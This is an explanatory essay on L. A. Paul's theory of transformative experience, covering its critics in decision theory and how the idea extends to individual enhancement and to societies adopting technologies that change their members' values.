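# Transformative Experience and the Adoption of Technologies That Change Our Values

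## What a transformative experience is

A transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about most. Becoming a parent is the standard example; going to war, emigrating and religious conversion are others. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the term this meaning in a 2014 book, *Transformative Experience*, and cognitive scientists have since adopted it. Such experiences pose a problem for the usual account of sensible choice, in which a person works out what each option would be like and picks the one they would value most. A society may face a similar problem when it decides whether to adopt a technology that will change its members' values.

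In *Becoming a Vampire*, the book's opening chapter, Paul (2014) asks the reader to imagine having a single chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and permanent. It brings new senses, speed and immortal strength, but vampires must drink blood, which can come from a cow or a chicken, and keep out of the sun. All the reader's friends, whose interests and lives are much like the reader's own, have already accepted. They are delighted, and they say that nobody can understand what it is like to be a vampire without becoming one.

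The reader cannot weigh a vampire's life against a human one, because they do not know what being a vampire is like. The friends' enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence, because they now want what vampires want. In a later retelling in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) suggests that the bite itself may have twisted their desires.

### New knowledge and new values

An experience is *epistemically transformative* when it gives someone knowledge of what something is like that they could get only by having the experience. Paul's everyday example is the durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that she had never eaten. Some people call it the king of fruits, while others compare eating it to eating vanilla ice cream next to a sewer. Newcomers can't learn from such descriptions how durian will taste to them or whether they will like it, but they can find out by eating a mouthful. Doing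 so doesn't otherwise change their lives. Whether an experience is epistemically transformative depends on the person, since somebody who grew up eating durian learns nothing of this sort from eating another.

An experience is *personally transformative* when it changes a person's core values or their sense of who they are. This can happen without any radically new kind of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a young Russian aristocrat who holds socialist ideals and expects to inherit a fortune. He fears that he may lose his ideals once he has the money, and he asks his wife to think of him, if that happens, as someone who no longer exists. He presumably already has a fair idea of how the rich live, because he comes from an aristocratic family.

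A change of character like this often builds up over years, as *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues many transformative experiences do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives love as an example. A first coffee or dinner together transforms nobody, but decades later each partner may have become someone they could not have imagined at the start.

Becoming a parent gives people both new knowledge and new values. Paul argues that the knowledge is new because what the bond between parent and child is like depends on the particular child, who does not exist when the parents decide. They can know at most some general features of the bond beforehand. The bond then changes their values, and they may come to care about the baby more than about themselves. Paul thinks that learning what the experience is like is part of what reshapes a person's values. She does not assume that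 the result is happy. Some people get roughly what they expected, and some find that accepting the difficulty in exchange for the joy does not suit them. Parenthood surprises others but changes them until they welcome it.

An experience counts as transformative in Paul's sense only if it does both. Many such experiences, like bereavement and serious illness, happen to people without their choosing them. A *transformative choice* is one in which at least one option leads to a transformative experience.

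### Knowing what it is like

Paul's claim about knowledge relies on a well-known thought experiment in the philosophy of mind, which Frank Jackson introduced in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Mary is a brilliant scientist who specializes in vision but has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She knows which wavelengths of light from the sky stimulate the retina, what the nervous system then does, and how this leads someone to say "the sky is blue". One day she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would then learn what it is like to see red.

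Jackson meant the story to prove that there are facts beyond the physical ones. He had given up that conclusion by the time of his interview with Garvey (2011), in *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, and Paul does not need it. The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow had objected that Mary gains the ability to picture red but learns no new fact. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, replied that she gains factual knowledge too, and that powers of imagination are irrelevant.

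The ability to imagine an experience matters a great deal when making a decision, whether or not Mary also learns a new fact when she first sees red. People usually approach a large decision by imagining the possible futures and noticing which one appeals to them. Mary could learn from her books that most people enjoy a red sunset, but she could not picture one to find out how much it would please her. Her case is purely epistemic, since nothing in the story suggests that seeing a tomato changes what she values most. On Paul's view, prospective parents, like Mary, cannot imagine what a large part of their own future would be like.

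### Expected utility and the two doubts

Paul takes expected utility theory as her standard of rational choice. A utility is a number that represents how strongly someone values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. According to the theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the decision whether to take an umbrella on a long walk.

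| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Dry but encumbered: 5 | Dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | Wet: 0 | Dry and free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Now suppose that a second walker minds the rain a little less and assigns the outcomes utilities of 4 (dry but encumbered), 2 (wet) and 8 (dry and free). Both walkers rank the three outcomes in the same order. But for the second walker, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so this walker should leave it. Knowing which outcomes are better is therefore not always enough to make the decision, because the calculation also depends on how much better they are.

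Epistemically transformative experiences cause difficulty here. Faced with pineapple or durian for breakfast, a person who has never tasted durian has a utility for eating the pineapple but none for eating the durian. Paul describes the missing utility as undefined, at least for someone who wants to choose by taste. This hardly matters at breakfast, because the person can toss a coin, but it matters much more when the choice affects the next twenty years. Much of what Paul's critics dispute is whether statistics and other people's testimony can supply the missing utility.

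The other doubt is whether the table should use the values of the present self or the future self. Suppose someone with no wish for children values a child-free life at 7 and parenthood at 3, but has excellent evidence that, after having a child, they would value parenthood at 9 and their old life at 2. Every value in the table is now known, but staying child-free is the better choice only if they use their present values. If they use the later ones, they should have the child, and the formula does not settle which set to use. Paul describes a case of this form, without the numbers, and draws the uncomfortable conclusion that someone who simply maximises utility should replace their present self with one who will be more satisfied.

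With these invented numbers, the person will prefer whichever life they choose. If they stay child-free and otherwise unchanged, they will still prefer that life by 7 to 3, and if they become a parent, they will prefer parenthood by 9 to 2. It is also unclear whether the parent's 9 is larger than the child-free person's 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when utilities represent preferences, one person's 10 need not equal another's 10, because no single preference ranking covers both people. The same problem seems to apply to one person before and after a deep enough change.

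The idea that a choice can alter the standard for judging it is older than Paul's work. In the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020), Marcus Arvan traces it to Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who argued in 2006 that "big decisions" leave a person with no stable set of utilities to maximise. Arvan also reports R. A. Briggs's observation that preferences can shift without any transformative experience, so the puzzle about whose preferences to use predates Paul's cases and extends beyond them.

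That seems right, but the combination still makes matters worse. The young Russian at least understands both sets of values. He can ask whether wealth would teach him something about property or merely make him selfish, and he can take precautions. Someone who does not know what the later life is like finds that question much harder to ask. They may have reliable evidence that they will come to love the new life and still be unable to tell, from the inside, whether the change would be a discovery or closer to a corruption.

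### Values, preferences and norms

Philosophers of technology and decision theorists write about changes in what people want, but they do not always mean the same thing. *Values* are what someone holds to be good or important, such as privacy, loyalty or the welfare of animals. *Preferences* are rankings of particular options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "this person prefers X to Y", whereas the word "good" can apply to a single thing. A *moral norm* is a rule about how people ought to behave that members of a group expect one another to follow.

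The post gives the example of a person who values privacy, prefers sealed letters to postcards, and lives among people who observe a norm against opening other people's mail. If letters became much more expensive, the person might switch to postcards but value privacy just as much. Or they might stop caring about privacy but still not open their neighbour's mail, because everyone expects them not to.

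Preferences often depend on purposes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A change in someone's preferences is therefore weak evidence that their values have changed. Paul uses "core preferences" to mean something much closer to values than to a preference for wood over bricks.

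*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) separately lists moral norms, values, beliefs and practices as things that technology can alter. A change in values raises Paul's problem most directly, because people use their values to judge whether a change was for the better. Someone who starts driving to work because petrol has become cheap can later judge the switch by standards they held all along. But if they used to care about quiet streets and no longer do after ten years of driving, they have lost one of the standards by which they might have found fault with the switch.

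### From one person to many

One of Paul's cases involves a technology, the cochlear implant, a device that can let a deaf person hear. She considers a man, deaf from birth, who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and is wondering whether to get one. He cannot know what hearing is like until he hears, and hearing may greatly change how he lives. Parents face a similar decision for their deaf children, usually before the child is three.

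Each family in that position decides about one child, but together their decisions change the alternatives available to later families. If most families choose the implant, fewer people remain to sustain the Deaf community, and a family that declines cannot preserve the old alternatives by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related observation about education, which shapes students who then shape the surroundings of those who come after them.

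A widely used technology can change values in the same way. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, propose that values are tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience and partly share with their society. If that is roughly correct, a technology that gives millions of people the same unfamiliar experiences may shift their shared values, perhaps within a few years of adoption. People adopt it without knowing what living with it will be like, and later judge it by values that it helped to form.

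Widespread adoption also removes a source of advice. A prospective parent can talk to people who had children and people who did not, and both groups will still be there in ten years. Once nearly everyone has adopted a technology, there may be few people left who can describe life without it from daily experience. Paul's vampire story has this feature, although she uses it to make a point about testimony. All the reader's friends have already become vampires, so even a reader who refuses the bite cannot go back to their old life, because they will be the only human among their friends.

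## Whether one person can choose such an experience rationally

Paul's argument is about choosing by imagining what each option would be like. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that nobody can rationally decide in this way about having a child, whether they end up having one or not. Her reasoning, together with a point that she develops further in her book, has four premises:

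1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least an approximate utility for each outcome.
2. In choices such as parenthood, the utility of an outcome depends largely on what living it would be like for the person choosing.
3. Nobody can know what a transformative experience would be like before having it.
4. The experience will also change the utilities themselves.

The first three premises are enough to establish the conclusion, because a person who does not know what an outcome would be like can only guess its utility. Paul thinks that relying on this guess would be unreasonable even if it turned out to be correct. The premise about changing utilities adds a separate problem, which is whether to use the person's present or future values.

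Paul does not claim that people are wrong to have children or should be unhappy with their choice. Her argument is about people who choose based on what they expect parenthood to be like, so it does not apply to someone who has children because they need an heir or more help on the farm, as people once did.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, object that the argument would rule out far too much. Suppose Jackson's scientist Mary leaves her black-and-white room and someone asks her on a date. Accepting has some small chance of leading to parenthood, so she needs a utility for parenthood to work out the expected utility of accepting. Almost every decision has some chance of leading to a new experience, so if the argument were right, Mary could decide hardly anything rationally. Paul's later work concentrates on high-stakes decisions, which narrows the conclusion,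 but the objection is still a reason to suspect that one of the premises is too strong.

### Choosing without utilities

Decision theorists have rules for people who know very little. Someone who follows the *maximin* rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while someone who follows *maximax* picks the option with the best possible outcome. Neither rule requires probabilities, but Paul replies that both require utilities. In an unfamiliar restaurant in the American Midwest, a cautious diner can order the steak because they know roughly how bad chewy seafood would be. A visitor to Australia choosing between marmalade and Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, can't apply either rule if they have never tasted anything like Vegemite. They can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes, but they don't know how delicious or how disgusting it might be.

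In *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, Friedman (2015) makes the more basic objection that decision theory does not require people to have good grounds for their preferences. Suppose an ice-cream maker brings out two flavours, Abracadabra and Zoolander, and someone strongly prefers one without knowing what is in either. Under the theory, they can rationally act on that preference, and so can someone who badly wants to have a child. Friedman attributes the problem to two requirements that Paul adds, that people must inform their preferences and that they must do so by imagining the outcomes.

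Paul holds people to a higher standard than maximising utility given their beliefs. In her example, a traveller who takes the train because of an irrational belief that the plane will crash chooses irrationally, even if the choice maximises utility given that belief. Villiger (2024) describes her as using decision theory to guide deliberation. Many economists use it only to check whether a person's choices are consistent, and by that standard becoming a parent can easily be rational. Friedman seems right that Paul has not found a fault in decision theory itself. But someone deciding whether to have a child wants to know what to prefer, and hearing that any consistent preference is rational is little help.

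### Reasons other than what it is like

Many reasons for having a child have little to do with how parenthood feels. Friedman mentions wanting to give someone life and being able to afford a child. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) thinks parenthood offers something deeply meaningful, which may make it worthwhile even if it leaves people less happy day to day. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025), some philosophers hold that people can understand this meaning beforehand. If so, they may be able to estimate the value of parenthood without imagining how it feels.

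Sometimes a person can rationally choose a transformative experience because the alternative is bad enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes McKinnon's case of someone considering a gender transition who is severely depressed and at risk of suicide. They may not know what life after transition will be like, but they know a good deal about how bad their current life is.

Paul replies that the unknown part of an outcome's value could outweigh all the rest. She accepts that the known part can outweigh the unknown when little is at stake. If the Australian tourist industry paid foreigners well to try Vegemite, the money would be reason enough to try it. But she thinks that what life as a parent is like is more likely to determine whether having a child was worth choosing.

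This reply works only if the unknown value could be almost any size. Someone with good evidence that parenthood would be somewhere between tiring and delightful could set limits on its value, and then ask whether their other reasons were strong enough. The reply therefore depends heavily on what people can find out beforehand, which most of Paul's critics have focused on.

### Similar experiences and imagination

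Harman says she did know what parenthood would be like. She has a sister seven years younger, toward whom she sometimes felt like a parent. She had also watched a close friend bring up a baby, and had loved the baby herself. When she had her own child, she felt a new kind of joy, but she had expected to, and loving the child felt much as she had imagined.

Paul thinks that looking after other people's children is too different from having one's own. It teaches someone how to hold a bottle, but it does not bring the bond or the hormonal changes that come with having a child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies to Harman that Harman's earlier experiences may have been close enough to having a child after all. In that case, they had already transformed Harman, and having a child was not transformative for her.

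This answer protects the premise by making it nearly true by definition, and it leaves open how many prospective parents could not have known what parenthood would be like. Those who already have a child mostly could have known. The blog post *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) points out that anyone deciding whether to have a second or third child knows a lot about parenthood from the first.

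In *What Imagination Teaches*, Kind (2020) argues that far fewer experiences are beyond imagination than Paul supposes. Skilled imaginers can build up to an unfamiliar experience from familiar ones, which Kind calls scaffolding. For example, someone who has babysat for an evening might try to use that experience to imagine a month of broken sleep, and then years of responsibility. On this view, parenthood is harder to imagine than babysitting, but only by degree. Arpaly, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, thinks that people often fail to consider the details. Most people, for example, have never realised that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, though they could have worked it out.

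Scaffolding requires related experience, and a person deaf from birth has very little from which to imagine hearing. Even a prospective parent cannot check whether they imagined parenthood accurately until after having a child, when it is too late to inform the choice. Villiger reports a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones, though they may predict both poorly. This is a difficulty for Paul's account, which implies that transformative outcomes should be much harder to predict.

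### Testimony and the mystery box

Someone who cannot imagine an experience may still be able to learn whether it is worth having. Dougherty and colleagues describe a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, where customers have an experience that almost none of them have had before. Entry is free, and thousands have gone in, all of whom say they greatly valued the experience. In a similar case from Harman, the Wonderful Mysterious Box, the people who have opened the box also seem to be leading more fulfilling lives. It would be reasonable to enter the closet or open the box without any idea of what the experience is like.

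Real cases work in the same way. People who have never been tortured do not know what it is like, but they have good reason to refuse it. Mixed reports can be useful too. If half the people who eat durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating, a newcomer can estimate their chance of liking it at 0.5 and decide based on their attitude to risk. Dougherty and colleagues add that behaviour is evidence even when nobody can testify. We can tell that a dog racing along a beach with its tail wagging is enjoying itself, although no human knows what it is like to be a dog.

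Paul (2019) replies that someone who hears that motherhood will make her happier still does not know what being a mother will be like, which can matter to her for reasons other than happiness. Paul's 2015 article gives a more pointed reply, using the example of Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because of survey data. The surveys that Paul cites were mixed and, on the whole, discouraging. One analysis found no group of parents, whatever their income, sex or education, that reported higher emotional well-being than people without children. Another found higher life satisfaction among fathers but not among mothers. Paul thinks it would be bizarre for Sally to set her own feelings aside and rely on the surveys.

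Dougherty and colleagues see nothing bizarre in Sally changing her mind because of the surveys. She wanted to know whether parenthood would satisfy her own preferences, and the surveys gave her evidence about that. Paul also holds that such a choice would be inauthentic, because it does not come from imagining the future from the inside. They answer that authenticity may well require people to aim at what they themselves want, but that it has no obvious bearing on how they find out whether they will get it. That seems right, since people do not usually regard a decision as less their own because they took advice.

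The closet case itself is less disputed. Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul has accepted, in correspondence, that testimony can be enough in a case like that. She worries instead about experiences that people describe very differently. Dougherty and colleagues reply that wide disagreement makes any outcome hard to value, whether or not the experience is new.

### Whose testimony applies

The philosopher Sarah Moss has defended Paul on this point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her argument with an example about childbirth. Suppose that half of all people who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural, an injection for pain relief, do so. Someone unsure whether she will have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance of a miraculous birth is 50 per cent, because she can't rule out belonging to a group with a different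 chance.

The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose she values a miraculous birth at 10, any other birth at 2 and not giving birth at 4. If her chance of a miraculous birth is 0.5, giving birth has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so she should go ahead. If her chance is 0.1, the expected utility is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so she should not. With epidurals, she could at least look up the figures for each group. But whether someone will love being a parent may depend on a trait that no survey has recorded, or one that appears only after the child arrives.

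Friedman is impatient with worries of this sort. Someone who has never met a shark might, for all they know, enjoy being attacked by one, and nobody thinks this possibility makes it irrational to avoid an attack. But people who have survived shark attacks agree that they were unpleasant. When nearly all the reports agree, any group of exceptions must be small, and a person can reasonably assume they are not in it. When reports divide evenly, there may well be two kinds of people, and someone who has not had the experience may not know which kind they are.

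Even so, Moss's argument concerns knowledge, while expected utility theory requires only reasonable estimates. Sharadin (2015) argues that the ordinary way of deciding whether to have children needs only reasonable expectations to be rational. Someone who has no idea which group they belong to can use the overall figure until they learn more. They will be less sure of their choice, but that does not seem to make it irrational.

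### Utilities that change

*Transformative Choices* (Chang 2015) begins with a joke in which an angel offers the head of a philosophy department wisdom, truth or ten million dollars. She chooses wisdom and is silent for a while. When a colleague asks her to say something, she replies that she should have taken the money. Testimony would not have solved her problem, because even if she had known in advance exactly what she would come to think, she would still have had to decide whether that later opinion should count.

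Villiger reports a simple answer from Isaacs, that standard decision theory uses only the preferences a person has when choosing. On this view, someone who cares nothing now for what a parent would value has no reason to become a parent, however content they would be afterwards. Most people do care to some extent about what their later selves will want, which is partly why they save for retirement. They can count that concern among their present preferences, but the theory does not settle how strong it should be. Dougherty and colleagues accept that a change in core preferences makes decision theory harder to use, but they regard the problem as familiar and think it has nothing to do with the newness of the experience. Richard Pettigrew has proposed using a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves. Paul objects that this treats a person's own future selves as if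 they were other people.

Sometimes it may be right to treat a person's future self as somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Chan's reply to Pascal's wager, the claim that everyone has reason to try to believe in God because the reward might be infinite happiness. Chan argues that if faith would turn an unbeliever into a different person, in the sense that matters for self-interest, the happiness would go to somebody else. This seems too strong for parenthood, since most new parents still keep their old promises and worry about their old debts. It is more plausible for a change that would leave a person caring about hardly anything they cared about before.

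Critics have a weaker answer to the problem of changing utilities than to the problem of ignorance. Similar experiences, imagination and testimony can reduce ignorance by giving a person a more accurate picture of their later values, but the person must still decide how much authority to give those values. As Harman warns, being glad about the choice later does not settle that question either.

### Discovery, aspiration and commitment

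Paul proposes that people can still choose by asking instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become, however it turns out. They can answer this beforehand, because the value of finding out does not depend on what they find.

According to Villiger, this proposal "found little favor", and the main difficulty comes from Paul's own argument that the unknown feel of an outcome could outweigh any other reason for choosing it. If so, it could also outweigh the value of discovery, and she has not explained why discovery should be an exception. The proposal also doesn't help someone choose between emigrating and having a child, since they would discover something either way. *Choosing to be changed* adds that the proposal leaves out moral reasons and a person's existing sense of who they are. For example, a couple who have a child to find out what it is like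 seem to overlook the child's interests.

Agnes Callard's alternative is *aspiration*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can act for the sake of a value they do not yet fully grasp but are trying to acquire. Someone who wants to appreciate wine cannot at first taste what experts taste, but gradually learns to by drinking attentively and learning from people who know more. Callard calls the learner's early, provisional reasons *proleptic*. She thinks becoming a parent is often similar, because people decide in the middle of a long period of learning and thinking about parenthood. Aspiration gives a person a reason to pursue one new life over another, which the wish for discovery does not.

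Aspiration takes time, however, and requires at least a dim idea of the value in question, so it does little for someone with one chance to become a vampire, or for a couple surprised by a pregnancy. Working one's way into a value is also not enough to show that it was worth acquiring. A cult recruit may study hard, hope to understand, and gradually come to see the point, and from the inside this could look very much like learning to appreciate wine.

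Chang suggests that a choice can itself transform the person who makes it. In most of the cases discussed so far, a later event changes the person. Mike May, for instance, became a different sort of person after 43 years of blindness, when an operation partly restored his sight. But a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up a life of luxury to volunteer in a war zone may change who she is simply by making that choice. Chang argues that when a person's other reasons do not settle what to do, they can commit to one option by an act of will, which gives them a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits to being a parent in this way need not predict how parenthood will feel.

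If commitments can create reasons, people could justify anything by deciding to do it. Chang cites Jerry Cohen's example of a Mafioso who acquires a reason to shoot his enemy in the kneecaps merely by choosing to. She answers that commitments can create reasons only within limits, and the Mafioso presumably has strong reasons against shooting anyone. But this restriction is hard to apply to transformative choices. A person has to judge that their other reasons leave the matter open, and they may be unable to tell, because the experience they cannot foresee might supply a decisive reason on one side. The surgeon may also find that a year in the war zone destroys the commitment that led her to go.

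### Choosing to enhance oneself

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply Paul's argument to technologies that would improve people's bodies, minds or moral capacities. Transhumanists, who want humanity to take control of its own evolution by such means, usually present enhancement as the rational course. Lyreskog and McKeown's case against them has three premises:

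1. A choice is rational, by the standard of the person's own values and preferences, only if they consider enough relevant information.
2. By definition, nobody can get enough of that information before a transformative experience.
3. Enhancements can be transformative experiences, or can cause them.

They conclude that in some cases it may be impossible, even in principle, for a person to make a rational choice to enhance themselves.

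A game show illustrates what counts as enough information to choose rationally. A contestant who wants to win as much money as possible has to pick one of two boxes. One is orange and fluffy and makes a faint noise, while the other is purple and shiny and makes a loud one. These facts alone don't help the contestant choose. If the host says that fluffier boxes are more likely to hold the bigger prize, the contestant has relevant information, though perhaps not enough. If the contestant then learns that the purple box always holds the bigger prize, they can choose rationally.

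Lyreskog and McKeown support the claim that enhancements can be transformative by comparing them with seeing the Earth from space. Many astronauts have described a lasting change in how they regard the planet and other people, and reading earlier astronauts' accounts does not seem to have made the experience less transformative for later ones. The experience did not always make them happier. Buzz Aldrin returned from the Moon without any sense of purpose and struggled with alcoholism for years. Lyreskog and McKeown think that a huge increase in intelligence, or a merging of several minds into one, would be even harder to foresee. On moral enhancement, they quote a person diagnosed with psychopathy who reported having feelings at between zero and two out of ten that most people have at seven or eight. Ordinary moral feeling might be unlike anything such a person has known, and a greatly enhanced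 moral sense might be equally new to everyone else.

The premise about information is subject to the same dispute over testimony. Astronauts cannot convey exactly what they saw, but a prospective astronaut can still learn something from their reports about whether the trip is worth making. Unlike prospective parents, the first users of a radical enhancement would have no such reports. Nobody has ever had an IQ of 500, to take Lyreskog and McKeown's example. The first person to accept such an enhancement would be like the first customer at the Mystery Closet, so the argument is strongest for them. Later users would have some testimony, but it would come from people whose values the enhancement had already changed.

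Lyreskog and McKeown do not think that most enhancements would be transformative, or that choosing a transformative one is irrational in every respect. A person might rationally choose one to explore new states of mind, to change for the sake of changing, or to fit in with a group whose members have already had it. They do not favour a ban, since people are free to make other transformative choices, such as becoming parents or astronauts. They would prefer a better decision process, in which other people support the person and share in deciding.

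They also suggest that refusing can be rational, because people know what their present life is like. Paul, by contrast, thinks that choosing to stay childless because of what one imagines parenthood would be like is no more rational than choosing to have a child on that basis. The game show example seems to support Paul's view. If the contestant could see $1,000 in one box, they still wouldn't know whether the other box held more. Lyreskog and McKeown acknowledge that someone might argue this way, but say that the argument would still have to be made.

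Their argument does not cover two other kinds of rationality. A choice might be *objectively* rational, whatever the person prefers, or *socially* rational, because it is good for society. Supporters of moral enhancement often appeal to the social kind, arguing that technology has made it easy to do enormous harm and that humanity may not survive unless people come to care about strangers as they care about those close to them. Lyreskog and McKeown respond that if individuals have no rational grounds of their own for accepting an enhancement, the social case for it is also in doubt. This does not clearly follow, since people can reasonably make sacrifices or take risks for the sake of others. But the social case requires a judgement about what is good for society, and people with a greatly enhanced moral sense might judge that differently from their unenhanced predecessors.

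## Whether a society can face a transformative choice

Governments may have to decide whether to permit such enhancements. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) considers radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond what is possible now, and describes a "social analogue" of the individual's transformative choice. A nation state might adopt a policy whose consequences its citizens would have rejected had they known about them in advance. The citizens might still welcome those consequences later, because the policy had given them new standards for judging it.

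Philosophers have written little about this collective problem, and Blackford discusses it in only a few paragraphs. A much larger literature covers group agency, or whether an organised group can believe things, want things and act. That literature began decades before Paul's book and mostly deals with other questions.

Putting a society in the place of the person in Paul's argument gives these premises:

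1. To choose rationally, a society needs at least an approximate value for each outcome.
2. The value of adopting a technology depends largely on what life with it would be like.
3. Nobody can know what that life would be like before living it.
4. Living with the technology will also change the values by which the society judges it.

A person who makes a transformative choice also lives with the result and may later change their mind about it, but in a society these roles can fall to different people. A legislature may make the decision, millions of people will live with it, and some of those who eventually judge it may not have been born yet.

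### Who has the experience

The second premise assumes that life with the technology is like something for somebody. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) considers whether that somebody could be the group itself. List defines an agent as a system that has beliefs about its surroundings and desires about how they should be, and can act on both. A firm, a court or a state can meet this definition if its members are organised in the right way, but the shoppers in a supermarket at a given moment cannot. Two people carrying a piano downstairs are acting together, but their individual intentions explain what they do, so there is no need to treat the pair as a further agent.

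An agent in this sense can be aware of things without feeling anything. The FBI, for example, is aware of a fact in an investigation if it has an explicit belief about it and can retrieve and report it. List compares a university that closes its offices for the vacation and responds only to emergencies to someone asleep. But List tentatively argues that groups have no experiences, relying on integrated information theory, a disputed view on which a physical system is more conscious the more it integrates information. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent* also defends the possibility of group consciousness, though of a kind very different from that of the group's members.

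This dispute probably doesn't matter much for decisions about technology. Someone who wonders whether the United States should adopt a technology wants to know how it would affect Americans, not whether the country as a whole would enjoy it, so the second premise has to be about the society's members.

This weakens the third premise, at least when an institution decides. Paul thought it would be bizarre for Sally to set aside her own feelings about motherhood and rely on surveys. But a health ministry has no feelings of its own to set aside, and it ought to consult surveys. Even if it is inauthentic for a person to choose a life from statistics, that objection doesn't seem to apply to a ministry.

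Voters are in a different position, because they may well decide by imagining life with the technology, and they have to imagine it for other people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's place in society shapes their experience, and that members of one social group generally find it extremely difficult to tell another what their lives are like. When a mostly hearing electorate votes on funding for cochlear implants, few voters know what it is like to be deaf from birth, and none who grew up hearing can find out what it is like to hear for the first time as an adult.

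### Whether a society has values of its own

A society that takes its values from majority opinion may not have a consistent ranking of its options. Suppose three groups of equal size disagree about whether to ban a technology, try it or adopt it fully. The first prefers a ban to a trial and a trial to adoption. The second prefers a trial, then adoption, then a ban, and the third prefers adoption, then a ban, then a trial. Two groups prefer a ban to a trial, two prefer a trial to adoption, and two prefer adoption to a ban. Every citizen has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a circle. Even before the technology has changed anyone, this society cannot satisfy the first premise by counting votes.

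A majority vote on a decision can also conflict with majority votes on the reasons for it. Suppose all three members of a committee think they should adopt a technology only if it is both safe and fair.

| | Is it safe? | Is it fair? | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes directly on adoption, it rejects the technology by two to one. If it votes separately on safety and fairness and bases its decision on those results, it adopts the technology. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. To be consistent, the committee has to go against its own majority on at least one question.

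The case helps explain what List and the philosopher Philip Pettit mean by treating groups as agents over and above their members. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List describes their joint book as arguing that social scientists often need to attribute beliefs and aims to groups as well as to individuals, but that group agency still has "individualistic" foundations. The committee's verdict comes entirely from its members' opinions and its voting procedure, yet most members may reject it.

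A society's official values can therefore change just because its procedures change. If the committee switches from voting on adoption directly to voting on the reasons for it, it will go from rejecting the technology to approving it, even though none of its three members has changed their mind. Official approval of a technology is therefore weak evidence that living with it has changed what people care about.

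### How a vote can change when nobody's mind does

Suppose that 60 of a society's 100 voters oppose a technology, which spreads anyway because shops are free to sell it. Over the following decades, 30 of the opponents die, and 30 new voters who grew up with the technology and support it take their place. The society now favours the technology by 70 to 30, so it has reversed its judgement without any voter changing their mind.

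None of these voters needs to have had a personally transformative experience. The surviving opponents still object, the original supporters still approve, and the new voters never held the earlier values. So the fourth premise can be true of a society without being true of anyone in it. Conversely, if 20 opponents and 20 supporters had switched sides, 40 people would have changed their minds, but the vote would still have been 60 to 40 against.

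The result would also have been 70 to 30 if 30 opponents had tried the technology and changed their minds, but that vote would be better evidence in the technology's favour. Unlike new voters who have never lived without it, those 30 people could compare life with and without the technology and say what they had got wrong. New desires might still explain their enthusiasm, as with the vampires, but others could question them about it.

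Young people seem to get some of their values from the conditions they grow up in. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite Ronald Inglehart's work on how secure people felt in their formative years. Scarcity tends to make people value conformity and security more, while stability leaves more room for autonomy and self-expression. In an interview, Naudet (2022), in *The Digital World Shapes New Social Structures and Conventions*, presents research by Roberta Katz and colleagues on "Generation Z", whose members grew up with constant internet access and developed different attitudes and values from their elders.

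Growing up with a technology may also feel different from adjusting to it. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) hypothesises that younger users are more likely to start out thinking of AI as sentient, while older users who come to that view may find the change more destabilising. If so, a society's view of AI could change a great deal while few people notice a change in themselves.

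A person whose values change can at least be said to have made the choice themselves. In the voter example, the people who judge the technology at the end are partly different from those who judged it at the start, so the choice raises an ethical question about what the earlier voters owed the later ones, as well as a question of prudence.

### Whether anyone makes the choice

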